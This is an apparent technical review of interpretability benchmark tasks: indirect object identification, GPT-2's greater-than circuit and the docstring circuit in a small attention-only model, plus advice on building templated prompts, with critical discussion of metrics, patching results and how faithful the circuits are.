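*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026) examines how much of the long circuit the task requires, using tiny models trained only on a symbolic version of IOI. A sequence consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker at which the model must give the other name. There are six names and no other words. The models have no MLP layers and no normalisation.

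With one layer and one head, the model learned to answer with one of the two names in the sequence but gave each a probability of about a half. With one layer and two heads it was right every time, even though the two models have the same number of parameters. The first head attends to both of the opening names and raises both. The second raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. Writing *c* for the direction of the correct name and *w* for the wrong one, their outputs are roughly

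(*c* + *w*) + (*c* − *w*) = 2*c*

The real heads match this only approximately, but it shows why one layer can be enough. Heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output, so no head can detect the repeated name and pass that information to another, as happens in GPT-2. Here nothing has to be passed on, because the two heads' outputs are added together. A hand-built model could do this more plainly, with one head that adds both opening names and another that subtracts the third name, so that Mary plus John minus John leaves Mary.

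There are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The perfect score was therefore achieved on the training data, and Adhikari could not test whether the model would handle unseen pairs of names. This hardly matters for the question of what the task requires, since one working example shows that choosing the unrepeated name does not in itself need a long chain of heads.

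The comparison with GPT-2 is harder to interpret. In the symbolic version, the repeated name is always in third place, so the model can subtract it without searching for it. In English, the names can be almost anywhere, and the model has to find the repeated one first. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because the same parts must serve many tasks. That is plausible, and head 10.7 is a good example of a part that does more than this one task. But the experiment changed the sentences, vocabulary and training at once, so we can't tell which change made the short solution possible. Training the same small models on the 15 English templates would be a fairer test.

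Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. It solved the task too, but in a different way. Accuracy collapsed when he removed the first layer's output from the second layer's queries, so the model relied on both layers even though one would have been enough. A tiny model's success on IOI is thus weak evidence that a larger model's circuit will be short, particularly if the tiny model only had to learn that task.

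## Greater-than: many right answers and a numerical rule

The IOI study explained how attention heads move a name to the end of a sentence but explained little about the MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues chose a task in which the MLPs do most of the computation. GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. Copying 17 or 32 from the prompt gives a wrong answer, and any of 67 other tokens is correct.

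### The prompts

Every prompt has the form "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX runs from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98. The researchers used FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, to find 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as "coma" and "dynasty". GPT-2 reads each start year as two tokens and can complete the end year with one.

This works only for years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in two, so Hanna and colleagues left out multiples of 100 and the years of the 1900s, which it keeps whole. They also dropped start years ending in 99 or 01, because no two-digit year comes after 99 and no usable one comes before 01.

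Anyone rebuilding the dataset should generate the list of years from the tokenizer instead of relying on published counts. The paper mentions 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899, but seven centuries with 97 start years each give 679. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) reused the task and gave the centuries as 12 to 18.

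The prompt supplies the century of the end year, so the model only has to choose the last two digits. It can usually predict the century too. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17", GPT-2 still assigned at least 89% of its probability to valid continuations.

### Scoring an answer with many right tokens

The main metric is probability difference, the total for valid years minus the total for invalid ones, with the start year itself counted as invalid:

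probability difference = Σ *p*(*y*) over *y* > YY − Σ *p*(*y*) over *y* ≤ YY

The second metric, cutoff sharpness, compares the years on either side of the start year:

cutoff sharpness = *p*(YY + 1) − *p*(YY − 1)

Both range from −1 to 1. Here are three invented models answering the prompt about 1732.

| Answer | Model A | Model B: always 99 | Model C: even over later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 to 30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
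| 31 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 34 to 99 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Tokens that are not years | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability difference** | **0.80** | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| **Cutoff sharpness** | **0.06** | **0** | **0.015** |

Model B gets a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Its cutoff sharpness shows this, because it is zero for every start year except 98. But cutoff sharpness doesn't measure how well a model follows the rule either. Model C follows the rule perfectly and still scores lower than model A, which sometimes breaks it. A clearly positive cutoff sharpness is evidence that the answer depends on the start year, but there is no particular value that a good model should reach.

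On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely answer was always a valid year. Its probabilities jumped just after the start year, YY, and fell again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because wars and pilgrimages in its training data seldom lasted longer.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which follows how abilities develop during training, turns the same score into an accuracy, the share of prompts on which probability difference is positive. It puts chance at one half, which is about right for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all two-digit years. But model B would score 100%, so the accuracy also needs a check that the start year affects the model's answer.

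### What the 01 prompts remove

In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which uses greater-than as one of its benchmarks, describes this as removing the lower bound, since nearly every two-digit year is later than 01. The noun, the century and the prompt length stay the same, so patching cannot reveal the components that encode how long a coma usually lasts or that a year should come next.

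Hanna and colleagues advise giving the corrupted prompt a different correct answer from the clean one, but their own 01 prompts meet this only loosely, because every year after 1732 is also after 1701. A model that spread its probability evenly over 02 to 99 after reading "1701" would still score 37% when judged against 1732. The corruption works because GPT-2 favours years soon after the start year, so after "1701" it gives a lot of probability to years too early for a war that began in 1732.

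Changing the start year to 01 works less well as a corruption when the original year is already close to 01. O'Neill and Bui replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their values on 01 prompts and got an average probability difference of −40%, with a standard deviation of 55 percentage points. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in the original start year, since changing 05 to 01 leaves most of the model's answers valid, while changing 80 to 01 does not.

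The swap also changes how strongly GPT-2's relevant heads attend to the start year, as well as which number they carry, because these heads attend unusually weakly to a start year ending in 01. Hanna and colleagues found that corrupting only the queries and keys of these heads reduced the circuit's performance by about 15%.

### From the start year to the later years

To find the circuit, the researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching. They first corrupted each component's direct path to the logits at the last position, one component at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects. Attention heads have to bring the number "32" to these MLPs from its earlier position.

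The next rounds traced the inputs to those MLPs. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relied on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Attention comes before the MLP within each layer, so a head in layer 8 can supply MLP 8. The circuit therefore has seven heads and four MLPs.

Two figure captions in the paper name heads 7.11 and 8.10 where the text has 7.10 and 8.11. The text is probably right, because an appendix describes 7.11 as outside the original circuit. Later papers also disagree about which heads belong to the circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists eight, adding 6.1, and O'Neill and Bui count nine. A paper that scores a search method against the greater-than circuit should therefore list the heads it used.

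The circuit's heads attend from the last position to the start year's final two digits. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens it would favour by itself. The start year ranked highest in the vocabulary. So the heads output "32", a wrong answer, and the MLPs have to turn it into a preference for 33 and above.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were also in the IOI circuit as induction heads, which suggests that they find the number by induction. The final "17" repeats an earlier "17", so an induction head there would attend to the "32" that followed the first one. If so, the circuit relies partly on the repeated century, and the model might use other heads on a prompt without it. *Beyond Components* (2025), which splits heads into smaller parts, examined 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1 on this task and reported that several separate directions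 target the same number token.

The four MLPs use the start year differently. The researchers corrupted either an MLP's direct path to the logits or its paths through later MLPs, and measured how far performance dropped.

| MLP | Pattern in its output | Drop, direct path | Drop, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Follows the start year, with no cutoff | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises the years after the start | 28% | 32% |
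| 10 | Raises the years after the start | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start | Not given | No later MLP |

MLP 8 thus mainly prepares the input for the other MLPs. Of the three MLPs with a reported figure, MLP 10 has the largest direct effect. MLP 11 adds a limit on how long the event lasts, which the rule does not require.

### Testing the circuit

In the main test, the model received the normal prompt only along the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt everywhere else. Probability difference was 72.7%, which the paper gives as 89.5% of the original, though the rounded figures work out at 89.0%. Cutoff sharpness was 8%, compared with 6.0% for the full model. Hanna and colleagues note this increase, but it is a small departure from the model's behaviour rather than an improvement, because a faithful circuit should match the model.

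The reverse test corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model normal. Probability difference fell to −36.6%, close to the −40% that O'Neill and Bui measured on their own prompts with every head corrupted. Apparently almost nothing outside the circuit can supply the start year, unlike in IOI, where other heads made up for most of the loss of the name movers.

This was a harsher test than the one for IOI, in which Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports 76.8% for the hand-found greater-than circuit without ablating most MLPs, so MLPs outside the circuit probably account for some of the missing performance. Hanna and colleagues also tried other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits with none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs did very badly. Those that kept at least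 one route from the input through a head and an MLP to the logits did better with each further component they shared with the original.

The circuit as described starts at the attention heads, but an appendix extends it back to the tokens. At the position of the start year, MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 build the value that the later heads read. When everything outside the extended circuit was corrupted, except the inputs to the later heads' queries, the probability difference was 71.5%, so the extension lowered it very little.

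### Inside MLP 10

The path patching shows where GPT-2 compares the years but not how. The model may represent years in order, and the MLPs may use this order. Hanna and colleagues reduced the input of MLP 8 to two dimensions and found the start years arranged in sequence around a curve. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, had the same arrangement, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, did not. Much of the order was already present in the token embeddings.

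But when they removed the dimensions that held this order, performance hardly changed. A stronger method erased all information about the start year that a linear function could extract from the heads' output, but this lowered probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. These removal experiments show that the neat curve may be a by-product rather than the explanation.

The researchers then turned to the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10. Corrupting most of them one at a time made almost no difference. Each neuron has a fixed set of output weights, and the prompt determines only how strongly it is active, so for start year *s* its contribution to the logit of year *y* is

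*a*(*s*) × *w*(*y*)

The start year can scale this pattern up or down but cannot move its cutoff, so computing greater-than requires adding the effects of several neurons. For example, three neurons might become active when the start year reaches 25, 50 and 75, each lowering the logits of all years up to its own threshold. With a start year of 60, the first two are active. They lower the logits for years up to 25 twice and those for 26 to 50 once, and leave 51 to 99 unchanged. This puts the cutoff at 50 instead of 60, and neurons with thresholds between 50 and 60 would bring it closer.

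GPT-2's neurons are less tidy than this. One of the ten most important raises late years whatever the start year. Another lowers all years, only when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century. Added together, the top ten give a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 give a much clearer one.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to find a shorter description in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. They ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and picked the transcoder features for MLP 10 whose activity varied most. The top ones respond to start years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow, much like the invented neurons above. These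 features also receive information about two-digit numbers through head 9.1, which agrees with the original circuit.

A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching them took many more neurons. But the transcoder never recovered the full performance, and adding the feature with the 24th-largest variation made the score drop sharply, because that feature raises all years equally. Transcoders are also trained to use few features, so the short description is partly a product of the method. Range features plausibly describe roughly what MLP 10 does, but GPT-2 may compute the same output in a more complicated way.

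### Other prompts and other models

Hanna and colleagues next tried prompts that keep the two-digit answer but change the setting. They ablated everything outside the original circuit and measured how much of GPT-2's performance remained on each new prompt.

| Prompt, with 32 as an example | What GPT-2 does | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Gives later years | Recovers 98.8% |
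| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Gives higher numbers | Recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Gives higher numbers | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 added |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Wrongly gives later years | Produces the error |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Wrongly gives higher numbers | Produces the error |
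| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Repeats 32 | Not used |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16" | Gives numbers on both sides of 32 | Not used |

The two rows where GPT-2 is wrong are the most informative. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, and years BC count down, yet GPT-2 gives larger numbers in both cases. Path patching showed that GPT-2 used the same components as in the original task, and corrupting them improved the answers. If the researchers had tested only prompts where a larger number is right, they could have concluded that GPT-2 recognises when the rule applies.

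GPT-2 also failed on sequences with an exact answer. The correct continuation of "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" is 05, but on sequences like this GPT-2 often added one to the last number, even though the steps were always larger than one. This failure involved other heads and MLPs.

Another experiment in the paper suggests what activates the circuit. The researchers gave GPT-2 lists of four-digit numbers from one century in random order, so any continuation was reasonable. After a short list, the model mostly predicted a number larger than the last one, and the greater-than circuit was again responsible. This preference faded as the list grew and was gone by 20 numbers. GPT-2 seems to predict a larger number by default, and to stop only after many numbers in random order.

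Whether other models work the same way is less clear. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters each. In each model, he replaced the outputs of the five heads chosen for attending to the start year with averages. The share of prompts on which the model's top answer was right fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. Replacing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any of them.

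OLMo and OLMoE still need attention to the start year despite the small drops, because only attention heads can bring it to the last position. Other heads probably carry it too, or carry it by way of another token. The preprint's results also call for caution. It reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so something in its set-up may differ. At most, the preprint shows that heads with the right attention pattern may matter a lot in one model and little in another.

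### Between memorisation and generalisation

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. The transfer to prices and lists and the ordered representation of years suggest some general knowledge of numbers, but they could not show that the model depends on the ordered representation, and GPT-2 fails at "less than". They also point out that the circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads deliver the start year and the MLPs raise the probability of the years the model has memorised as later. Hanna and colleagues were more confident in the conference proceedings abstract, where they called the mechanism "complex but general". They dropped "but general" from the final version of the paper, rightly, given the errors on BC dates.

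The phrase "in between" blurs two issues on which the evidence differs. One is when the circuit becomes active. GPT-2 has clearly not memorised particular sentences, since the circuit responds to prompts about wars and prices, and to random lists. But it also becomes active too readily, as in the BC error, where the MLPs compare the numbers correctly but the sentence requires the opposite comparison.

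It is still unclear whether the MLPs compare magnitudes or look up answers in a table. Each two-digit year is a single token, so a table with 100 rows would implement the rule completely, and GPT-2 had plenty of opportunity to learn every row. Generalisation is usually tested on inputs that were not in the training data, but that is impossible here because there are only 100 inputs and all of them are common. The range features of Dunefsky and colleagues don't settle the matter, because either a coarse table with overlapping rows or a general comparison of magnitudes could produce such features. It is safer to say that the circuit generalises over contexts, and that nobody has shown whether or how it generalises over numbers.

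### What the task adds to a benchmark, and what it costs

Greater-than tests whether a method can find MLPs that compute something, which IOI hardly does. For each component, a researcher can also plot a grid of 97 start years against 100 possible answers. A copied start year appears as a diagonal line and a greater-than rule as a triangle. A component that favours late years regardless of the start year appears as a vertical band, so it is hard to mistake for one that compares years. With IOI, each component gets only a single number for its effect on the choice between two names.

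The drawback is a more awkward metric. With up to 97 right answers, there is no natural pair of tokens to compare, and probability difference does not split into a sum of contributions from each component, as a logit difference nearly does. Probability difference also mixes two kinds of failure: preferring the wrong years and putting less probability on years overall. Suppose a patch raises the probability of tokens that are not years from 0.06 to 0.50 in model A above and shrinks all the others in proportion. Probability difference falls from 0.80 to 0.43, although the model's preferences among the years have not changed.

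The task also depends heavily on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits 1732 into "173" and "2", or into four digits, the prompts are unusable without a redesign. Even when the split is right, researchers need to check which years are usable for each model. Xu had to leave out the 1900s for all three of his models. They also need to check the position of the start year, because a noun that takes two tokens moves everything after it by one place. *Copying Before Suppression* therefore locates the start year separately in each tokenised prompt.

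## Docstring completion: a small model with several possible algorithms

The third standard task was studied in a much smaller model, and the circuit found by hand accounts for less of the behaviour. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a four-layer model picks the next argument name in a Python docstring. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained the model on ordinary text and Python code. It has eight attention heads in each layer and no MLPs, so there are 32 components to examine, compared with 156 in GPT-2 small.

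### Finding the task

Heimersheim and Janiak found the behaviour by scanning Python code for passages that the four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model. Such a gap suggests a computation that needs all four layers. Docstrings were the clearest example. In one common style, each line starts with ":param" and an argument name, and the names follow the order of the function definition. Given a function with the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and docstring lines for the first two, the model should predict "files". It was right on about 75% of prompts like this, even though all the names and descriptions were random.

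This kind of scan takes little compute to find candidates, but here the gap was weak evidence about the depth the task requires. The finished circuit needs at most three heads in a row, so a three-layer model should be able to implement it. Heimersheim and Janiak attribute the difference to coincidence, and they later found that three-layer models with MLPs can do the task. Nanda noted that he had trained these models on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python, so the weaker one may have had too little data or capacity.

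### Three ways to reach the same name

At least three rules give "files" in the example above:

- Find the name from the previous docstring line in the function definition, and give the name that comes after it there. Heimersheim and Janiak call this docstring induction.
- Count the lines, and give the third argument on the third line.
- Exclude the names that the docstring has already used, and prefer the earliest of those left.

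Adding arguments to the definition makes the rules give different answers. The second function in this table comes from the prompt at the start of the report, and the count excludes "self".

| Rule | Arguments "load, size, files, last"; docstring so far "load, size" | Arguments "files, obj, state, size, shape, option"; docstring so far "state, size" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the preceding name | "files" | "shape" |
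| Count lines | "files" | "state" |
| Exclude used names | "files" | "files" |

Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly certain that the model follows preceding names and also counts lines to some degree, which surprised them because either rule alone would be enough. A brief check suggested that the counting was less robust. They did not investigate the counting further, and used prompts of the second kind to isolate docstring induction.

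On those prompts, the model picked the right name only 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six names. The logit difference between the right name and the strongest wrong one averaged 0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. This is a harder comparison than in IOI, where the right name is compared with a single fixed wrong name, but such a small difference still leaves little room to measure the effect of one head. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the counting rule, which now favours a wrong name.

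Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a later assessment of the circuit, does not mention this design. It objects that an algorithm that follows names and one that copies by position make the same predictions on the tested prompts. That is true of the original prompts but not of the ones with extra arguments, on which Heimersheim and Janiak based their circuit. The assessment also wrongly says the circuit is in GPT-2 small, a different and much larger model. It fairly criticises the study for taking all its evidence from templates.

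### Tracing one prompt with three corruptions

In the prompt with six arguments, the docstring has covered "state" and "size", and the right answer is "shape". Heimersheim and Janiak used three kinds of corrupted prompt, each of which removes a different piece of information:

- Random answer: a random word replaces "shape" in the definition.
- Random definition: random words replace "state" and "size" in the definition, but the docstring stays the same.
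- Random docstring: random words replace "state" and "size" in the docstring, but the definition stays the same.

All three corruptions keep the punctuation, the layout and the word "param", so patching cannot find what makes the model expect an argument name. The researchers patched in both directions and published the results of putting corrupted values into a clean run, although Miller and colleagues list the study under the opposite direction. For each corruption, the researchers first patched the whole residual stream at one position and layer at a time to see where the information was, then patched single heads to see which ones had moved it.

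With the random answer, patching the residual stream at "shape" ruined the prediction at every point before layer 3, the last layer. After that layer, only the final "param" mattered. Something in layer 3 must therefore copy the name from "shape" to the final "param", and patching individual heads suggested that heads 3.0 and 3.6 do this. From the final "param", both attend to all the argument names in the definition, but about twice as much to "shape" as to the others. These heads resemble the name movers in IOI, and Heimersheim and Janiak call them argument movers.

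The other two corruptions show how these heads find the right name. With the random definition, losing "size" did far more damage than losing "state", so the model mostly uses the name before the answer. The patches show head 1.4 copying this information from "size" to the comma that follows, and head 2.0 then copying it from the comma to "shape". The vector at "shape" then records that "size" came just before it. Both heads attend to the last few tokens, so they are called fuzzy previous-token heads.

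The random docstring again showed that "size" matters and "state" does not. This time head 1.4 acts as an induction head at the final "param", attending to "size" in the docstring because that word followed the previous "param". The vector at the final position now also contains "size".

| Layer | In the function definition | At the final "param" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it | Head 1.4 copies "size" from the docstring |
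| 2 | Head 2.0 copies "size" from the comma to "shape" | |
| 3 | | Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the two records of "size", attend to "shape" and copy it |

An ordinary induction head could not do this alone, because it would predict the token that followed "size" earlier, which in the definition is a comma. The extra step past the comma makes the circuit deeper.

A reader of the study asked why the model doesn't also copy the word two places after "size" in the docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak could only guess, because their patching would not reveal any component that prevents this. Copying that word would be equally wrong on the clean and corrupted prompts.

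### A position signal and other supporting heads

At the final "param", head 1.4 could attend to either "state" or "size" in the docstring, because both follow an earlier "param". It attends much more to "size", the more recent one. This preference seems to depend little on the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, because swapping them between the two names barely changed the head's attention.

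The signal comes mainly from head 0.4. This head gives nearly the same score to every token except a marker at the start of the text, which gets most of the attention. The attention weights must add up to one, so the marker's weight falls as the text goes on and more tokens share the attention. If all the scores were equal, the marker would get a tenth of the attention at the tenth position and a fortieth at the fortieth. The head's output therefore indicates how far into the text a token is. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns between "state" and "size" in the docstring, head 1.4 switched its preference to "state".

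Heads 0.4 and 0.2 did not appear in the three main patching experiments. Head 0.4 was absent because none of the corruptions changes the position of a word, and head 0.2 because its output depends on the word "param", which stayed the same throughout. Head 0.2 probably records that "size" follows "param", which makes the induction step possible. It is also the head whose behaviour changed when the researchers swapped "param" for "arg". They added both heads to the circuit by hand after a separate experiment on each, and were less confident about 0.2.

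Head 0.5 shows up in most of the patches, and patching it changes the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the model's average on this task. But forcing the head to attend only to the current token reduces the logit difference by less than 0.1, so it mostly transforms each token's embedding for later heads to use, rather than moving information between tokens. A method that looked only for direct connections between later heads and the token embeddings would miss part of the path through head 0.5.

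Head 1.2, the last of the eight, attends to earlier copies of the same name. Its effect is small. It seems to make the argument movers attend less to the docstring, so that the model repeats "size" less often.

### One head with several functions

Head 1.4 does two jobs in this circuit, and which one it does depends largely on the token at its current position. Heimersheim and Janiak tested this on very short texts with the same special token before and after three ordinary words. When the special token was "param", the head behaved like an induction head and attended to the word after the first copy. With a comma, it attended to the comma itself and the tokens just before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start marker, which usually means a head is inactive.

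The head seemed to treat a comma as a cue for induction when an equals sign appeared earlier in the sequence. This might be useful in function definitions with default values, such as "size=None, files=...", where the word just before the comma is no longer the argument's name.

In a follow-up study from November 2023, researchers examined head 1.4 on 5,000 samples of the model's training data, about 5 million attention patterns in total. They assigned a pattern to a category only if a simple description covered at least 95% of the attention. The head most often attended to recent tokens, and inactivity was the next most common behaviour. Many patterns fitted no category, including about 87% of those at two common kinds of line break. Many of these uncategorised line-break patterns seemed to go from one line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation, a behaviour the researchers would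 not have noticed if they had studied only docstring prompts.

The researchers then built a set of prompts for each of three functions and disabled the head at the relevant position by forcing it to attend only to the start marker.

| What head 1.4 does | Right next token, head intact | Right next token, head disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attends to a line break with deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
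| Attends to recent tokens | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the average probability of the right token fell from 0.87 to 0.40, so the head matters more than the accuracies suggest. The researchers designed these prompts to bring out each function, so the results show that each one can affect the output, but not how often it does so in ordinary text. The researchers did not find out how the head switches between functions. They think the model saves parameters by using one head for many purposes.

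Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small had a misleading name because one general function looked like a special response to IOI prompts. Head 1.4 is harder to describe because its different patterns may not come from a single function. A label such as "induction head" describes what a head does at certain positions on certain prompts. Knocking out head 1.4 everywhere would remove both records of "size", so the drop in accuracy would not show which one the model's accuracy depended on.

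### How well the circuit performs

As a final check, Heimersheim and Janiak resample-ablated every head outside a chosen set and counted how often the model picked the right name.

| Heads left intact | Right name |
|---|---|
| Guessing, for comparison | 17% |
| The eight heads: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 | 42% |
| Those eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| Those nine, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 | 56% |
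| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

These figures are probably less precise than they look. The researchers used batches of 50 prompts, and every measured accuracy in the table is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with each coming from a single batch. On 50 prompts, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the gain from adding head 1.0 is three more correct answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on 10,000 prompts with the same arrangement of arguments, and it picked the right name from 14 candidates 65% of the time. The gap between the eight heads and the best result is too large to be noise, but neighbouring rows might change order on new prompts.

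The added heads, 1.0 and 2.3, seem to matter only when the researchers have ablated most of the model. They help the reduced circuit reach 58%, but this is weak evidence that they contribute to the task in the intact model. The reduced circuit scores slightly higher than the full model, but that doesn't make it a better explanation. One likely reason for the higher score is that the ablation disables head 2.2, which appears to work against the right answer, like the negative heads in IOI.

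Researchers also disagree about which heads make up "the docstring circuit" and the positions where they act. The head-level version of *Docstring official* in AutoCircuit, a software library for testing circuits, includes all eleven heads. When Conmy and colleagues listed the circuit's individual edges, they left out heads 0.2 and 0.4 because what these heads do does not vary between the prompts. This version scored lower still. AutoCircuit places head 0.4 at the final "param", whereas Heimersheim and Janiak found its effect by changing its attention at the two names in the docstring.

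### What a partial circuit can claim

Heimersheim and Janiak acknowledged that their circuit recovers only up to half of the model's performance. The exact fraction depends on the comparison. The circuit's eight heads score 42%, which is three quarters of the full model's 56%. If the 17% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores, the fraction falls to 64%. It falls further, to about 45%, if the circuit is instead compared with the 72% that the model reached without its two harmful heads.

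The same eight heads look far worse or far better on other scores. Conmy and colleagues found that the average logit difference fell from 0.48 in the full model to −0.62 in the circuit, so on average the circuit gave a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Zhang and colleagues used mean ablation, and the eight heads scored 1.017 on a scale where 1 matches the full model, which makes them seem a complete explanation.

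But averages can match even when individual answers differ. Under the same mean ablation, the circuit gave the model's answer on 77.1% of the prompts that the model got right and 35.8% of those it got wrong. Weighted by how often the model is right, the circuit agreed with it on about 62% of prompts. With resample ablation, which is closer to Heimersheim and Janiak's own test, agreement was about 44%. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had given with similar confidence, the mean-ablated circuit still matched far more of the right ones, so close calls don't fully explain the difference.

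A circuit for docstring induction might fail to reproduce the model's mistakes because another rule causes them. If the model also counts lines, it should sometimes answer "state" in the example, and a circuit that only follows preceding names would not explain why. One could check this by listing the model's wrong answers. If counting causes the mistakes, the third argument in the definition should appear more often than the other wrong names. The circuit would then describe one algorithm reasonably well but only part of the model's behaviour, which is roughly what Heimersheim and Janiak set out to find when they added the extra arguments.

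Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the docstring circuit and several others through three strict tests. The docstring circuit failed the equivalence test, which requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often. It also failed the independence test, which checks whether the rest of the model still contains information about the task after the circuit is removed. It passed the minimality test, which checks for edges that matter no more than ones added at random. It therefore did slightly better than the better-known IOI and greater-than circuits, which failed all three tests. Passing only minimality is a modest success, though, because a circuit with no useless edges can still leave out important parts of a mechanism.

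The patching results for individual heads do not depend on the score of the whole set. Corrupting heads 3.0 and 3.6 in an otherwise normal run makes the model worse at predicting the right answer, and so does corrupting 1.4 or 2.0 at the positions in the table of steps. A low combined score means that other heads also contribute. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model contains a mechanism that finds the next name by matching the preceding one, but not that these eight heads are enough or that the model completes docstrings only this way.

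### The task as a benchmark

Experiments on the docstring model are fast because it is small. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) counts 1,281 edges in it, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues counted 1,377. The difference of 96 is exactly three per head, so they apparently included the links from each head's query, key and value to the head itself. Either count is small enough for a researcher to test every edge directly instead of estimating its effect.

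The docstring circuit is also deep for a small circuit. Besides the two argument movers, which write the answer, a search method has to find two separate routes for the word "size", one in the definition and one in the docstring, and connect them to the movers in different ways. The docstring route sets the movers' queries, and the definition route sets the keys they are compared with. Code also makes it easy to generate prompts in which everything except the structure is random, so the model cannot rely on knowing which names usually go together.

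The model has no MLPs, so only attention heads can carry the behaviour. This makes the behaviour easier to interpret, but it makes the task a poor test of methods meant for ordinary language models, because a method could handle MLPs badly and still do well. Zhang and colleagues also could not run Edge Pruning, a popular search method, on the docstring task because the official software does not support models without MLPs. Few people use this model for anything else, so knowledge of its circuit adds little to what researchers know about other networks. Heimersheim and Janiak had some early success in finding similar circuits in three- and four-layer models with MLPs, but those models were also small.

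The weak behaviour is the most serious drawback for most purposes, because patching has a small and noisy effect on prompts where the model scores the leading answers almost equally. But it is useful for studying mistakes. The docstring model made 3,536 mistakes on 10,000 prompts, so researchers have many wrong answers to test a proposed circuit on. GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher on only 884 of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 IOI prompts, and they left out greater-than because the model's top answer there is always valid.

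## Building the prompts and testing whether they stand for the behaviour

Programs generate the prompts for all three tasks by filling the gaps in a fixed text with words from a list. A researcher can produce thousands of matched examples this way, but the circuit may depend on anything the program never varies, such as the verb or sentence length.

### Writing the clean prompts

The first step is to write several templates that share the behaviour and little else. For IOI, the templates might differ in the verb, the distance between the names, and whether a place appears. Changing "store" to "school" does not make a new template, because the structure the model might rely on stays the same.

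The researcher then builds the word lists, keeping only words that the model's tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens, usually one, so that prompts from the same template line up token by token. Tokenizers tend to give single tokens to common words, so this filter also removes rare names, and the finding then applies only to common ones.

The program should also balance any feature that could give away the answer. In IOI, each name should be right as often as it is wrong, and the right name should come first in half the prompts. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small separately on the two name orders, patching each edge directly. The circuit found on ABBA prompts, which put the right name first, scored 0.87 on ABBA prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts, so a researcher who used only ABBA prompts would have missed how badly it handled the other order. The circuit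 found on BABA prompts scored 0.94 on BABA prompts and 0.93 on ABBA prompts.

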